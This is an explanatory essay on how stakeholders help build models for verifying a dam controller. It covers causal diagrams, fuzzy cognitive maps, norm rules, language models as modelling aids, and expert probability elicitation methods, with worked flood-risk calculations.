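Groups can draw causal loop diagrams without much preparation. Connolly and Doole (2024), in *An analysis of participants' introductory experience with causal loop diagrams (CLDs)*, used ready-made scripts in two workshops on water management in New Zealand to find out whether the method works for projects short of data, money and time. Fuzzy cognitive maps need only a little more preparation. The program MentalModeler lets people draw a map and see which factors would go up or down. *Towards Personalized Explanations for Health Simulations* (2025) notes that people have used it for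 over a decade, but that it suits small workshops better than large numbers of people working alone, because trained facilitators are not always available.

A Bayesian influence diagram has separate symbols for decisions, uncertain events and the outcomes people care about. It comes closest to what a verifier needs, but it is hard work for participants. If street flooding depends on four yes-or-no causes, they have to think about 16 combinations, and ten causes give 1,024. The standard form also doesn't allow loops, so if a flood makes residents clear the culvert more often, the modellers have to repeat the diagram for each period. Researchers have nonetheless used the method in interviews with lay people, for example about herring in the Central Baltic.

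Games can bring out behaviour that nobody thinks to mention. A farmer playing the game might open his drains as soon as his neighbour does, without ever having described this as a rule. The modeller can write that rule into an agent-based model, which simulates many individuals who each follow their own rules. But a flood in a game does no real damage, so players may take risks they would avoid at home. Kim and Tokunaga also want to use their lobster maps to model how individual fishers' decisions add up to the number of active boats in each region and month. *A Role-Based Multi-Agent Model for Climate Adaptation Deliberation Across Living Labs* (2026) represents each stakeholder as one simulated agent, which can have several roles. Workshop participants compare criteria two at a time, and the modellers turn their answers into approximate weights for the agents' priorities.

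A team at the dam could combine methods. Residents would probably mention the culvert while drawing a simple diagram, and the team could ask the demanding probability questions only about the few arrows that affect the safety bound most.

### The arithmetic of a fuzzy cognitive map

A fuzzy cognitive map runs in steps. At each step, every factor takes a new value from the factors that point to it:

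x_j(t + 1) = f( Σ_i w_ij · x_i(t) )

Here x_i(t) is the value of factor i at step t, and w_ij is the weight of the arrow from factor i to factor j. The function f usually maps the sum into a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Some versions add the factor's own previous value to the sum.

Suppose the residents draw three arrows: rain to blockage with weight 0.5, blockage to street water with weight 0.8, and rain to street water with weight 0.4. In a linear map, f leaves the sum unchanged. The modeller holds rain at 1 and starts the other factors at 0.

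| Step | Rain | Blockage | Street water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The values stop changing after step 2. The direct arrow from rain to street water contributes 0.4 and the path through the culvert contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the total effect is 0.8, half of it through the culvert. To test the effect of a clean culvert, the modeller holds blockage at 0, and street water settles at 0.4.

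The choice of f can change the result substantially. With the hyperbolic tangent, a common choice that keeps values between −1 and 1, street water settles at 0.65 and the culvert accounts for 41% of it. The logistic function, which keeps values between 0 and 1, turns a sum of 0 into 0.5, so under the rule above the map gives 0.60 for street water without rain and 0.71 with rain. Analysts therefore normally compare two runs of a map instead of interpreting a single value.

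### From weights to probabilities

The 0.8 in the linear map can't be read as an 80% chance of water in the street. If the residents added an arrow from gate releases to street water with weight 0.5, rain and releases at full strength would together bring street water to 1.3, and a probability can't exceed 1. The weights also have no unit of time, so it's unclear whether an 80% chance would apply to one storm or to a whole year.

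Participants choose weights mainly by comparing arrows with each other. If a more cautious group halved all three weights, the arrows would stay in the same order, but the total effect would fall from 0.8 to 0.3 and the culvert's share of it from a half to a third. Even the culvert's share therefore depends on whether people tend to choose high or low weights.

Before a verifier can use the map, the modellers have to define the event (say, 10 cm of water in the street at any time in the year), choose a time step and replace the weights with probabilities. They also have to add the gates, because the three-arrow map doesn't contain them and would give the same result for every gate policy.

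Suppose the group settles on the following invented figures. A heavy autumn storm comes in 20% of years, and never twice in one year. Debris blocks the culvert in a quarter of these storms. Under the developers' proposed policy, the street floods in 77% of heavy storms if the culvert is blocked and in 1% if it is clear. Then

P(flood in a year) = 0.2 × (0.25 × 0.77 + 0.75 × 0.01) = 0.04,

which is the residents' 4%. If the culvert never blocked, the result would be 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, the operator's 0.2%. None of these figures follows from the weights 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4.

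Once the model includes the gates, the group can also compare policies. A controller that lowered the reservoir before each forecast storm might cut the 77% to 15%, which would bring the yearly chance of flooding to 0.9%, within the limit. If nobody can say how often the culvert blocks, the modellers can over-approximate by assuming it blocks in every heavy storm. Under the proposed policy, the street would then have a 15.4% chance of flooding each year, nearly four times the residents' figure, so it is worth some effort to estimate the blockage rate well.

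### Community-based system dynamics for machine learning

Martin and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, wanted affected communities to help developers decide, early on, what problem a machine learning system should solve. Their main example is a tool that US health-care providers used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. Its developers measured need by past spending on a patient's care. African American patients had spent less because they had less access to care, so the tool often failed to identify them as high-risk, even when their illnesses were complex.

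The paper argues that community members with experience of the health system would probably have prevented this if they had taken part on equal terms. A causal diagram makes the claim plausible. The developers would draw an arrow from need to spending, a patient would add one from access to spending, and everyone could then see that spending depends on access as well as need. But the developers would first have to put spending on the diagram, because patients who only described their experience of hospitals would have no reason to mention the variable that an algorithm learns to predict.

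Community-based system dynamics goes further than most participatory modelling by teaching people to build causal loop and stock-and-flow models themselves. Martin and colleagues contrast this with methods that treat participants as informants. In the dam case, residents could revise the model after the council replaced the culvert, without waiting for the operator to organise another workshop. Learning to build models would also take far more of their time than an interview.

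Martin and colleagues cite evidence from fields such as public health, ecology and social work. They don't report a trial on a machine learning system, so their health-care case is an argument about what might have happened. The stock-and-flow model their method produces would give a verifier a better starting point than a fuzzy cognitive map, because it already has states, units and rules for change. Many such models are deterministic, though, so the modellers would still have to add probabilities.

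### Rules that non-programmers can write

Residents may also want to tell the controller what to do. Researchers have developed a small language that lets people without programming experience write "SLEEC" rules for robots and other autonomous systems. The rules are named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. Each has the form "when this happens, then do that", with an optional time limit and exceptions that begin with "unless".

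Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, set out a five-stage process. The team lists what the system can sense and do, writes rules with stakeholders, checks the rules against each other, builds them into the system, and verifies that the system obeys them. If any stage fails permanently, the project stops, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a useful outcome.

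One example is a care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes if someone is lying on the floor, unless the person doesn't agree. In that case, the robot must not call for four minutes. Rule-checking software finds that these rules conflict if a fire starts soon after a fall. One solution is to shorten the ban to one minute. A second check finds that the robot would leave an unconscious person on the floor, because they can't agree to a call. To fix this, the designers have to change the rule and give the robot a way to tell whether the person is responsive.

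The same could happen at the dam. Residents might write "when there is a storm warning, open the gates within two hours", and anglers might write "when people are on the banks, do not open the gates for three hours". Each rule is sensible, but no controller can obey both if a warning comes while people are fishing. The checker would find this conflict before anyone drowned, and the two groups could agree on a siren and a shorter wait. They would also discover that the controller needs a camera to detect people on the banks.

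SLEEC rules belong in the safety specification and can't replace an environment model. According to *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), they govern how a system responds to particular conditions and don't set its overall objectives. The rules also don't specify how often those conditions arise, so a controller could obey every rule the residents wrote and still flood the street in 4% of years.

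Trials suggest that the language is readable but that people need help writing in it. Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, asked eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor, a psychologist and two engineers, to write rules for several systems. They wrote 233 rules, and the software found 40 problems in them. Participants lost time to typing errors and undefined terms, which the early version of the tool didn't point out. The researchers then built an editor that catches such mistakes, and cut the explanations of conflicts down to the relevant facts. Four people tried both versions and were faster with the new one, although they worked on different cases each time. All the participants were professionals, so a trial with residents, or with the people a care robot looks after, would be a harder test.

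### Language models as modelling assistants

A language model can do much of the translation between ordinary speech and code. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) designed a workflow for this in March 2026, aimed at environmental planning with stakeholders. It has four steps:

1. The language model turns a plain description of a problem into a list of parts: what describes the state of the system, how it changes, what people can decide, what they want, and what is uncertain.
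2. It describes the same system from the viewpoints of different stakeholders, each with their own decisions and goals.
3. It joins these descriptions into one model.
4. It writes the model as a Python program.

A person checks the result of each step and asks for corrections until it is right. They use a checklist for the first three steps and software tests for the code.

The researchers tried the workflow on two hypothetical problems with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant, an OpenAI model. In the first, a town earns money from industry and farming that pollute a lake. If X is the pollution in the lake, a the amount the town adds each year and ε the natural inflow, then

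X(t + 1) = X(t) + a(t) + X(t)^q / (1 + X(t)^q) − b·X(t) + ε(t).

The fraction is pollution that the lake recycles, and b is the rate at which the lake cleans itself. Above a certain pollution threshold, the lake cannot recover. The second problem concerns a wind-power company that bids in an electricity market and pays a penalty when it delivers less than it promised. The researchers tried a full description of this problem and a brief one that left out many details. They ran each version four times and counted the rounds of correction.

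| Step | Lake | Market, full description | Market, brief description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the parts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Adding viewpoints | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Joining them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writing the code | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The code needed correcting even when the description was complete. In one run on the lake problem, the program searched for the threshold in the wrong range, used the wrong distribution for natural pollution, and looked for an uncertain quantity in the list of constants. After three corrections, it passed every test. When no regulator intervened, the finished programs matched the standard version of the lake model apart from random variation.

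This is good evidence that a language model can formalise what someone has clearly described. It is weaker evidence about working with stakeholders, because none took part. The researchers wrote the descriptions and judged the answers against them. They could fill the gaps in the brief description because they already knew what was missing. A team at the dam that had never heard of the culvert would not know to add it.

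Two benchmarks from spring 2026 cover more models. Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026), in *BEAMS*, tested whether language models could turn simple causal sentences into diagrams. The sentences described invented things with nonsense names, so the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Two of Google's Gemini models got all 24 right. But when Metcalf and Schoenberg gave the models short texts about real situations and looked for the mechanisms that experts considered essential, no model passed more than one of the three diagram tests. Three tests are very few, and the scores may already be out of date because AI companies have since released much stronger models. The advice from this work should stay useful for longer. Users get better diagrams if they spell out the variables, suspected feedback loops and boundary conditions themselves.

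At least one study has used automated interviewing with real people. Causal Map (2026) summarises an experiment in which an AI interviewer asked participants about problems facing the United States. Software then picked out the causal claims in the transcripts and combined them into maps. This method can reach far more people than a workshop can hold, but the maps show what people believe, and someone still has to turn them into a model that runs.

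### What a language model adds on its own

A language model will often fill the easy gaps in a stakeholder's account without being asked. Pei and colleagues see this as a strength, since general knowledge can complete a sketchy description. But they chose the Instant version of ChatGPT partly because the Thinking version kept adding components that nobody had mentioned. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, measured a similar tendency. On tests that limited the size of a diagram, models running in the cloud added extra links 33% of the time, and models running locally did so 49% of the time.

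An added assumption is hard to notice because it usually sounds reasonable. A language model specifying how long a blockage lasts might write that the council clears it within a day, which is true of many towns. If the council's crew takes three days, and a second storm can arrive in that time, the safety bound will be too low. Pei and colleagues' test would not have caught this, because it accepted any extra component that didn't contradict the original description, and the residents hadn't mentioned the crew.

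Language models can also drop existing parts of a formal model when they add new ones. Leitch's benchmark includes eight tests in which a language model must add to a diagram without changing the rest. Some passed all eight and others passed none. At the dam, the farmers' drains could disappear from the formal model when the residents add their culvert.

The risk is greater when a language model stands in for people who are absent. Pei and colleagues suggest that a language model can help define overlooked perspectives when a team can't involve everyone. In their tests, it inferred what a local community or a regulator would want when given little more than the group's name. *Automating Group Model Building Sessions with LLM-Based Agents Acting as Domain Experts* describes a system in which several language-model agents imitate a workshop of experts and draw a preliminary diagram before the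 modellers meet any stakeholders. CECAN (2025), a British research centre for policy evaluation, gives guidance on a more modest use, in which a language model extracts causes and effects from policy documents and research reports to make a first map.

Such drafts save time and can serve as checklists. A language model asked about flooding in towns would probably mention blocked culverts, because they are a common cause. It couldn't supply the fact that debris blocks this culvert in a quarter of heavy storms, because that figure comes from a log that one resident keeps at home and wouldn't be in the operator's reports either.

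In *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling*, Vanhee, Borit and colleagues (2025) list many possible uses for language models, including imitating stakeholders' views both while building a model and while judging whether its results are realistic. They warn that language models may leave out minority perspectives and suggest mechanisms that sound plausible but lack evidence. They want modellers to treat the output as provisional and check it with real stakeholders. That check is essential if the same language model imitates stakeholders at both stages, because it would be comparing its own idea of a tenant with a model built from that idea, and the two would naturally agree.

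### Back-translation

Translating the formal model back into plain words can expose such additions, as long as the translator works from the code. A language model that still has the workshop transcript in its context may describe what the residents said instead of what the program does. A fresh copy given only the program can't make this mistake. For simple models, a fixed template that turns each transition into a sentence is even safer.

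The source of each statement matters as much as its wording. Akash et al. (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, use a language model to draw fuzzy cognitive maps from text in three steps: it picks out the nouns, keeps those that can serve as factors, and then looks for weighted arrows between them. The model can quote the passage behind each decision, which helps to reduce invented links. In a back-translation, a sentence without a passage behind it is an assumption that someone added. For the dam, the sheet that residents receive might look like this:

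| What the model assumes | Where it came from | Residents' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debris blocks the culvert in a quarter of heavy autumn storms | Resident's log of call-outs | Correct |
| The council clears a blockage within a day | No source | Wrong, it takes about three days |
| Only branches and leaves block the culvert | No source | Wrong, a mattress did it once |
| Nobody is on the gravel banks after dark | No source | Ask the anglers |

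The third and fourth lines state what the model leaves out. These are the most useful lines and the easiest to forget, because an omission, such as the lack of mattresses, isn't written anywhere in the code. To find omissions, someone has to go through each part of the model and ask what else could happen there.

The same sheet works for simulated stakeholders. If the team used a language model to simulate the tenants, it can show the simulated statements to real tenants and count how many they reject. If they reject many, the team should discard the simulation. The simulation may also have left out things the tenants need to explain, so they should give their own account before they see the sheet.

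People tend to accept fluent statements without checking them, especially in a long list. The modellers could include a few deliberately false statements, tell participants they have done so, and see whether anyone objects. They can also describe a whole event: "After 60 mm of rain with the culvert blocked, water reaches the doorsteps at three in the morning." A resident who lived through such a night can compare the description with her memory, which is easier than judging a transition rule.

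Language models still make mistakes when they explain a simulation model. Metcalf and Schoenberg tested whether they could state which feedback loops drove a simulation and when, given an analysis that already contained the answers. The best language models passed five of the six tests and the weakest passed three. A human modeller should therefore check the explanation against the code before anyone else reads it.

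Back-translation checks whether a model matches what people meant, but they may be wrong about the river. It also takes time, and people won't read four hundred sentences. The modellers can shorten the list by changing each assumption in turn and keeping those that affect the safety bound most. If debris blocked the culvert in half of heavy storms instead of a quarter, the yearly chance of flooding under the proposed policy would rise from 4% to 7.8%, so the sentence about debris should go at the top of the list.

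## Asking non-experts for probabilities

Without the resident's log of blockages, the modellers would have to ask people how often the culvert blocks. If k is the chance that a heavy autumn storm blocks it, and the other invented figures stay the same, then

P(flood in a year) = 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.76k),

and the proposed policy stays within the 1% limit only if k is below about 5%.

Suppose the true value is 25% but residents put it at 3%. The verifier then passes a policy that actually floods the street in 4% of years. If the true value is 3% and residents put it at 25%, the developers choose a policy that keeps the reservoir lower than necessary, and the town loses stored water. Too much caution is usually the less serious mistake, but it can do harm too. A controller that released water before every forecast storm would send more surges past the anglers on the gravel banks.

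### How estimates go wrong

Most people give ranges that are too narrow. When researchers ask for a range that people are 90% sure contains the answer, the answer falls inside it less than half the time, according to Moore and Healy. The form of the question explains some of this. Mandelkern and a co-author describe a study in which people's 80% ranges contained the true answer 39% of the time when they gave the whole range at once, and 57% when they set each end separately. Professionals can miss just as often as novices, because their ranges tend to be centred nearer the truth but are also narrower. Modellers who treat the top of a range as a cautious value will miss hazards, because the top is too low.

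Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting too little. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. A facilitator who opens a meeting with the operator's 0.2% will therefore probably get lower estimates than one who opens with the residents' 4%.

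People also anchor on their own first answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people predicted measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish numbers and water temperatures. The 58 who stayed for a second round first saw and discussed their group's answers, but they typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates.

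Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes it as swapping a hard question for an easier one. Its effect seems to fade quickly. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that Americans buy more flood insurance in the year after a flood and then gradually return to their old level. Right after a flood, residents' estimates would be too high, which would make the controller too cautious. But even under the residents' model, most decades pass without a flood, so a team that arrives in an ordinary year is more likely to hear estimates that are too low.

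In an open meeting, people who are unsure may wait to hear what someone with authority thinks. The modellers then hear one person's opinion repeated and mistake it for agreement. If that person is the operator's engineer, the estimate will probably be too low. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of such deference, but their participants used code names and answered by email, which is very different from speaking in an open meeting.

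Fatigue is harder to assess. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, repeat advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable, but know of no study that measures how the number of questions affects the answers. At that rate, the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no causes would take about 51 days, and interviewees in the Central Baltic herring study tired of much shorter tables. The direction of the error from fatigue is unpredictable. A tired person might copy the previous answer, or put zero for every unusual combination, which would hide hazards.

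Some people gain from a particular answer. Farmers who fear an order to block their drains have a reason to understate how fast the drains run, and residents who want the controller gone have a reason to overstate the blockages. They may give biased answers without lying, since people also tend to overestimate the chance of what they hope for. The size of this bias depends on the stakes, so experiments with nothing at stake reveal little about it. The modellers can limit it by asking about things someone could check, such as how long the drains take to empty a field, instead of asking directly for the chance of a flood.

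Modellers have biases too. *No Stakeholder Is an Island*, a review of human problems in participatory modelling, suggests questions for modellers to ask themselves, including whether their skills are influencing their choice of method and whom they are committed to. It also calls for experiments to test whether such remedies work. Hanea and colleagues would prefer the analyst and the facilitator to have no stake in the decision, which would rule out the controller's developers.

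Modellers also write the questions, and people may misread them. Two of the reef questions turned out to be ambiguous, although the agencies that collect the data had reviewed them. One participant predicted 60 starfish per survey tow, then realised during the discussion that their answer should have been 0.6; the true figure was 0.14. A modeller who already believes the culvert hardly matters might assume a resident's "25 in 100" is the same kind of mistake and delete it, so it would be safer to ask the resident.

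### Stretching a range

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a four-step question. A participant gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how sure they are that the true value lies in that range. For example, a neighbour who has never seen the log might estimate that the culvert would block in at least 6 and at most 18 of 100 heavy autumn storms, with a best guess of 10. The neighbour might then say they are 50% sure that the true number is in that range.

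Other people will have chosen other levels of confidence, so the analysts stretch every range to the same level, usually 80%. If l, b and u are the low value, the best guess and the high value, and c is the stated confidence in per cent, the formula that Hemming and colleagues use is

low = b − (b − l) × 80/c = 10 − 4 × 1.6 = 3.6

high = b + (u − b) × 80/c = 10 + 8 × 1.6 = 22.8

They cut off impossible results, such as a negative count.

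The formula assumes that confidence grows in proportion to the width of the range. The neighbour's 50% range is 12 storms wide, so the 80% range is 19.2 wide and a 100% range would be 24 wide. The neighbour would have to be certain that the true figure lies between 2 and 26, which few people would accept. If confidence tailed off on each side like a bell curve, the same answers would give an 80% range of 2.4 to 25.2. The log's figure of 25 lies inside that range but outside the formula's 80% range.

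The method also doesn't specify whether the best guess is a mean, a median or the single most likely value, or how the remaining 20% is divided between the two ends, as Hemming and colleagues point out. If the 20% is divided evenly, the neighbour sees a 10% chance that the culvert blocks in more than 22.8 of 100 storms. If it all lies at the top, the chance is 20%. This ambiguity is acceptable for the stretch's main purpose of letting participants compare answers and correct any range that no longer matches what they believe. For a safety bound, the modellers should ask about the top end directly, for example whether 30 blockages would surprise the neighbour.

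In the dam example, stretching the neighbour's range changes the conclusion. The original range corresponds to a yearly flood chance of 1.1% to 2.9%, and the policy fails at both ends. The stretched range corresponds to 0.7% to 3.7%, so the policy might pass. A cautious modeller would use 3.7% until someone finds better evidence.

The four-step question reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. Across three studies of 79 epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. The four-step format seemed to do better than a three-step version, though how much better was very uncertain.

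Asking about 100 storms also gives the range a clear meaning, because its ends are guesses about a rate that someone could in principle count. With a one-off event, such as whether the dam's main gate will jam this winter, nobody could observe the "true" probability that the range is supposed to contain. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for a range in such cases, because it may make people think harder, but they would use only the best guess in the calculation.

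### Four protocols

A protocol is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining estimates. Four are common:

| Protocol | First answers | Contact between participants | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual interviews | One at a time | None | Average of all the answers |
| Sheffield framework (SHELF) | One at a time | Discussion led by a facilitator | An estimate the group agrees on |
| Cooke's method | One at a time, including test questions | None needed | Average weighted by test scores |
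| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | In private | Discussion of anonymous answers, then new private answers | Average, sometimes weighted |

**Individual interviews** demand the least from participants. The protocol that the UK's Medical Research Council developed for health decisions favours asking people how likely the true value is to fall in each of a set of intervals. One way is to have them place chips in bins. A resident with 20 chips might put eight on "5 to 10 storms" and two on "over 30". Soares and colleagues recommend such methods for people with little statistical training, though they found little or no evidence that any one protocol produces better results than another. Interviewing people separately prevents dominant speakers from swaying the others, but it also means that no other participant can point out a misreading like the starfish one.

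**SHELF** begins in the same way and then brings people together. The facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing everyone. If the group still can't agree, newer versions of the protocol allow an average. Hanea and colleagues cite a single test of SHELF's accuracy, in which three experts' joint estimate was better than any of their initial individual estimates. SHELF suits problems about which each person knows a little, as farmers and residents do about the river. But a group that wants to agree may settle on a range too narrow to reflect its members' real doubts, which would hide hazards.

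**Cooke's method**, which the risk analyst Roger Cooke developed, tests people before relying on them. For each question, a participant gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Some of these are seed questions, to which the analysts know the answers or soon will. A well-calibrated person's values should divide the true answers into shares e = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If s₁ to s₄ are the shares actually observed over M seed questions, the analysts calculate

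D = 2M × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / eᵢ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a D at least this large by chance. Analysts approximate it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Someone who answers ten seed questions and has one true answer below the range, one above it and four in each half scores 0.83, the highest possible score for ten questions. With three true answers below the range, three above it and two in each half, the score falls to about 0.002. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) treat any score above 0.05 as good and advise against reading much into differences above that level.

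A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges. Each person's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, as in this fictional example from a course at TU Delft:

| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.007% |
| B | 0.608 | 0.558 | 43% |
| C | 0.327 | 1.354 | 57% |

Expert A is precise but usually wrong and has almost no influence. Expert C outweighs the better-calibrated expert B by giving narrower ranges.

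This method has by far the most evidence, and much of it suggests that individual experts are often poorly calibrated. In the older studies, 73% of 322 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later studies were statistically accurate. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi tested the weights on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using about 80% of the seed questions and compared weighted with equal averages on the rest. The weighted averages had the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies.

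That advantage came from narrower ranges. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. A forecaster might accept slightly worse calibration in exchange for narrower ranges, but the case for weighting is weaker for a safety bound, where it matters most that the range contains the truth. Soares and colleagues add that the weights can favour people who are well informed but biased. The operator's engineer could answer every seed question honestly, earn a large weight and then give a slanted answer about the culvert.

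**IDEA** combines private answers with discussion. Participants investigate the question and answer it alone, usually in three or four steps. They then see everyone's anonymous answers and discuss the evidence and the wording, without having to agree. Each person then gives a second private estimate, and the analysts average these. In Hemming and colleagues' reef study, the typical group's 80% ranges contained the true answer for 69% of questions before the discussion and 77% after it. In the second round, six of the eight groups had more accurate best estimates than three-quarters of the individuals. The study had no control group, so a second attempt alone might have helped as much. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people together, so a dam team wouldn't need to question the whole town.

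Hemming and colleagues combined people's estimates by averaging the ends of their ranges, which Cooke and colleagues call a "rather severe mistake". If the engineer expects 0 to 2 blockages in 100 storms and a resident expects 20 to 30, the average range is 10 to 16, which contains no number that either of them expects. Averaging their whole distributions would keep both possibilities in the result.

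IDEA's sequence looks like the best starting point for a team at the dam because it deals with both misreadings and dominant speakers. People answer privately, discuss, and then answer privately again.

### Lay people and rare events

Nearly all of this evidence comes from professionals. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* counts anyone familiar enough with a subject to answer knowledgeably as an expert. The reef study offers some support for this broad definition, since years of experience and self-rated knowledge did not predict accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those their peers had recommended. But most participants had a scientific or management background, and only six had been nominated as "novices", too few for a firm comparison.

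Training may help people who aren't used to probabilities. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes a trial in which 153 business students forecast American football games over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training modestly reduced their overconfidence. Intelligence analysts who took a calibration course gave better ranges afterwards, but their underconfidence on questions with two possible answers got worse.

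Researchers have tested estimates of rare events even less than estimates by lay people. The reef questions were about quantities such as wind speed, which an instrument measures every day. Even trained experts struggle with very small percentages. Hanea and Nane note that some experts put the low end at exactly 0%, which the method doesn't allow, and that analysts then usually add a tiny amount to make the calculation work.

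Estimates of uncommon events can be far off. In a question from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, or 1.8%, but their middle estimates averaged 533, or 4.7%. Combining the experts' full distributions gave a middle value close to 200, which is a good reason to ask for ranges. Asking more people for a single number may not help. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) shows with simulated data that a few wild guesses can dominate the average however large the group is.

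### When there are few seed questions

Good seed questions come from the same subject as the real ones, have the same form and don't just test memory. Ideally, they concern something that hasn't happened yet but soon will. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, while Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more. Some may have to come from neighbouring subjects. Analysts studying a new combination of parasite and oyster in New Zealand asked about the same parasite in another oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* reports that two international specialists helped to write the 15 questions and therefore couldn't take part in the workshop.

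In a small town, perhaps two people know the culvert well, and under that rule the team loses its best participants if those two write the seed questions. The hazard also provides little material for seed questions, because the town has one such culvert and the street may never have flooded since records began.

Even a long test is weak evidence of how well someone estimates the chance of rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to events that happen 4% of the time. On 15 unrelated events of this kind, there is a 54% chance that none happens, and the person will look well calibrated.

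The team can still write seed questions about the more common steps that lead to a flood, such as how many times the grille will need clearing before Christmas, or how many hours the council's crew will take to answer the next call. The team will learn the answers within weeks, and the modellers need them anyway. But a resident who predicts debris well might be poor at judging how deep the water gets. If the seed questions are too different from the real ones, equal weights are a better choice, because experts' skill doesn't seem to carry over between distant subjects.

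Participants can also check each other. *Judgement Swapping and Aggregation*, by Lyon, Fidler and Burgman, reports an early experiment in which people were less overconfident when judging how likely someone else's range was to contain the true value than when judging their own. Neighbours could judge each other's ranges in private, with the names removed. This method needs no seed questions, but people who share a false belief about the river would approve each other's errors.

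If the safety bound still depends heavily on an untested guess, the team should collect measurements instead of asking for more estimates. A cheap camera on the grille would record every blockage, and after a few autumns the modellers would have to guess much less. Until then, they can use the top of the widest credible range and accept some lost water.

### Language models as interviewers and estimators

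An automated interviewer like the one in Causal Map's experiment could ask every household the four-step question in private, which would reduce deference, and over several short sessions, which would reduce fatigue. It could also ask people to confirm answers like 60 starfish. But one badly chosen example in its instructions, such as "say, 2 in 100", could anchor the whole town's answers in the same direction, and averaging can't remove a shared error. The team could test for this by giving different households different examples, or none.

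A language model can also give estimates. It has probably learned a lot about how often culverts block in general, so its estimate could help reveal a local one that is far too high or low. Residents should see the model's estimate only after they have given their first answers, or it becomes another anchor. A language model can also answer hundreds of seed questions, which would tire residents. The analysts would have to choose questions about events that happened after the model's training ended, because its training data might contain the answers to earlier ones.

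## When groups disagree about what exists and what words mean

If a farmer and a resident give different chances of "a flood", averaging their answers makes sense only if they mean the same thing by the word. They may agree on how much the river will rise and still disagree about what counts as a flood. More measurements of the river won't settle that disagreement, so modellers first need to find out whether people disagree about facts or about meaning.

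*Overlapping Ontologies and Indigenous Knowledge*, by the philosopher David Ludwig, describes a factual disagreement over the number of bowhead whales in Alaska. Scientists counted the whales by eye and estimated fewer than 3,000. Indigenous hunters objected that the count missed whales travelling under the ice when the open channels closed. A new census that allowed for this put the number at 6,000 to 8,000. Both sides meant the same animals and disagreed about how many there were, much as the dam operator and the residents disagree about a culvert.

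### From thresholds to sacred things

In the mildest conflicts of meaning, groups use the same word with different thresholds. The users of the flood model that Sterling and colleagues describe all measured flooding by depth, but disagreed about how deep the water had to be to count as flooding. Official definitions don't remove the problem. The US National Weather Service has set heights for "minor", "moderate" and "major" flooding at dozens of tide gauges, but its parent agency, NOAA, notes many cases in which floods with the same label had very different impacts.

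Other groups use different variables. Yucatec Maya farmers classify soil by properties that matter for how they farm, such as depth, stoniness and drainage. According to Ludwig, Western classifications such as the World Reference Base for Soil Resources often leave out these properties. If a land-use model doesn't record stoniness, adjusting its thresholds won't reproduce the farmers' distinctions.

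People can also divide the same thing differently. From 1972, US managers treated the cod off New England as two stocks. Fishers and biologists both saw differences within them in colour, shape, spawning and migration. A working group that included a former commercial fisherman eventually identified five populations, as NOAA Fisheries' *Study Sharpens Atlantic Cod Stock Delineation* (2023) reports. To see why the division matters for safety, suppose a "stock" of 1,000 tonnes really consists of two populations, of 900 and 100 tonnes, and a rule allows boats to catch 10% of the stock. The boats could catch the entire smaller population without breaking the rule.

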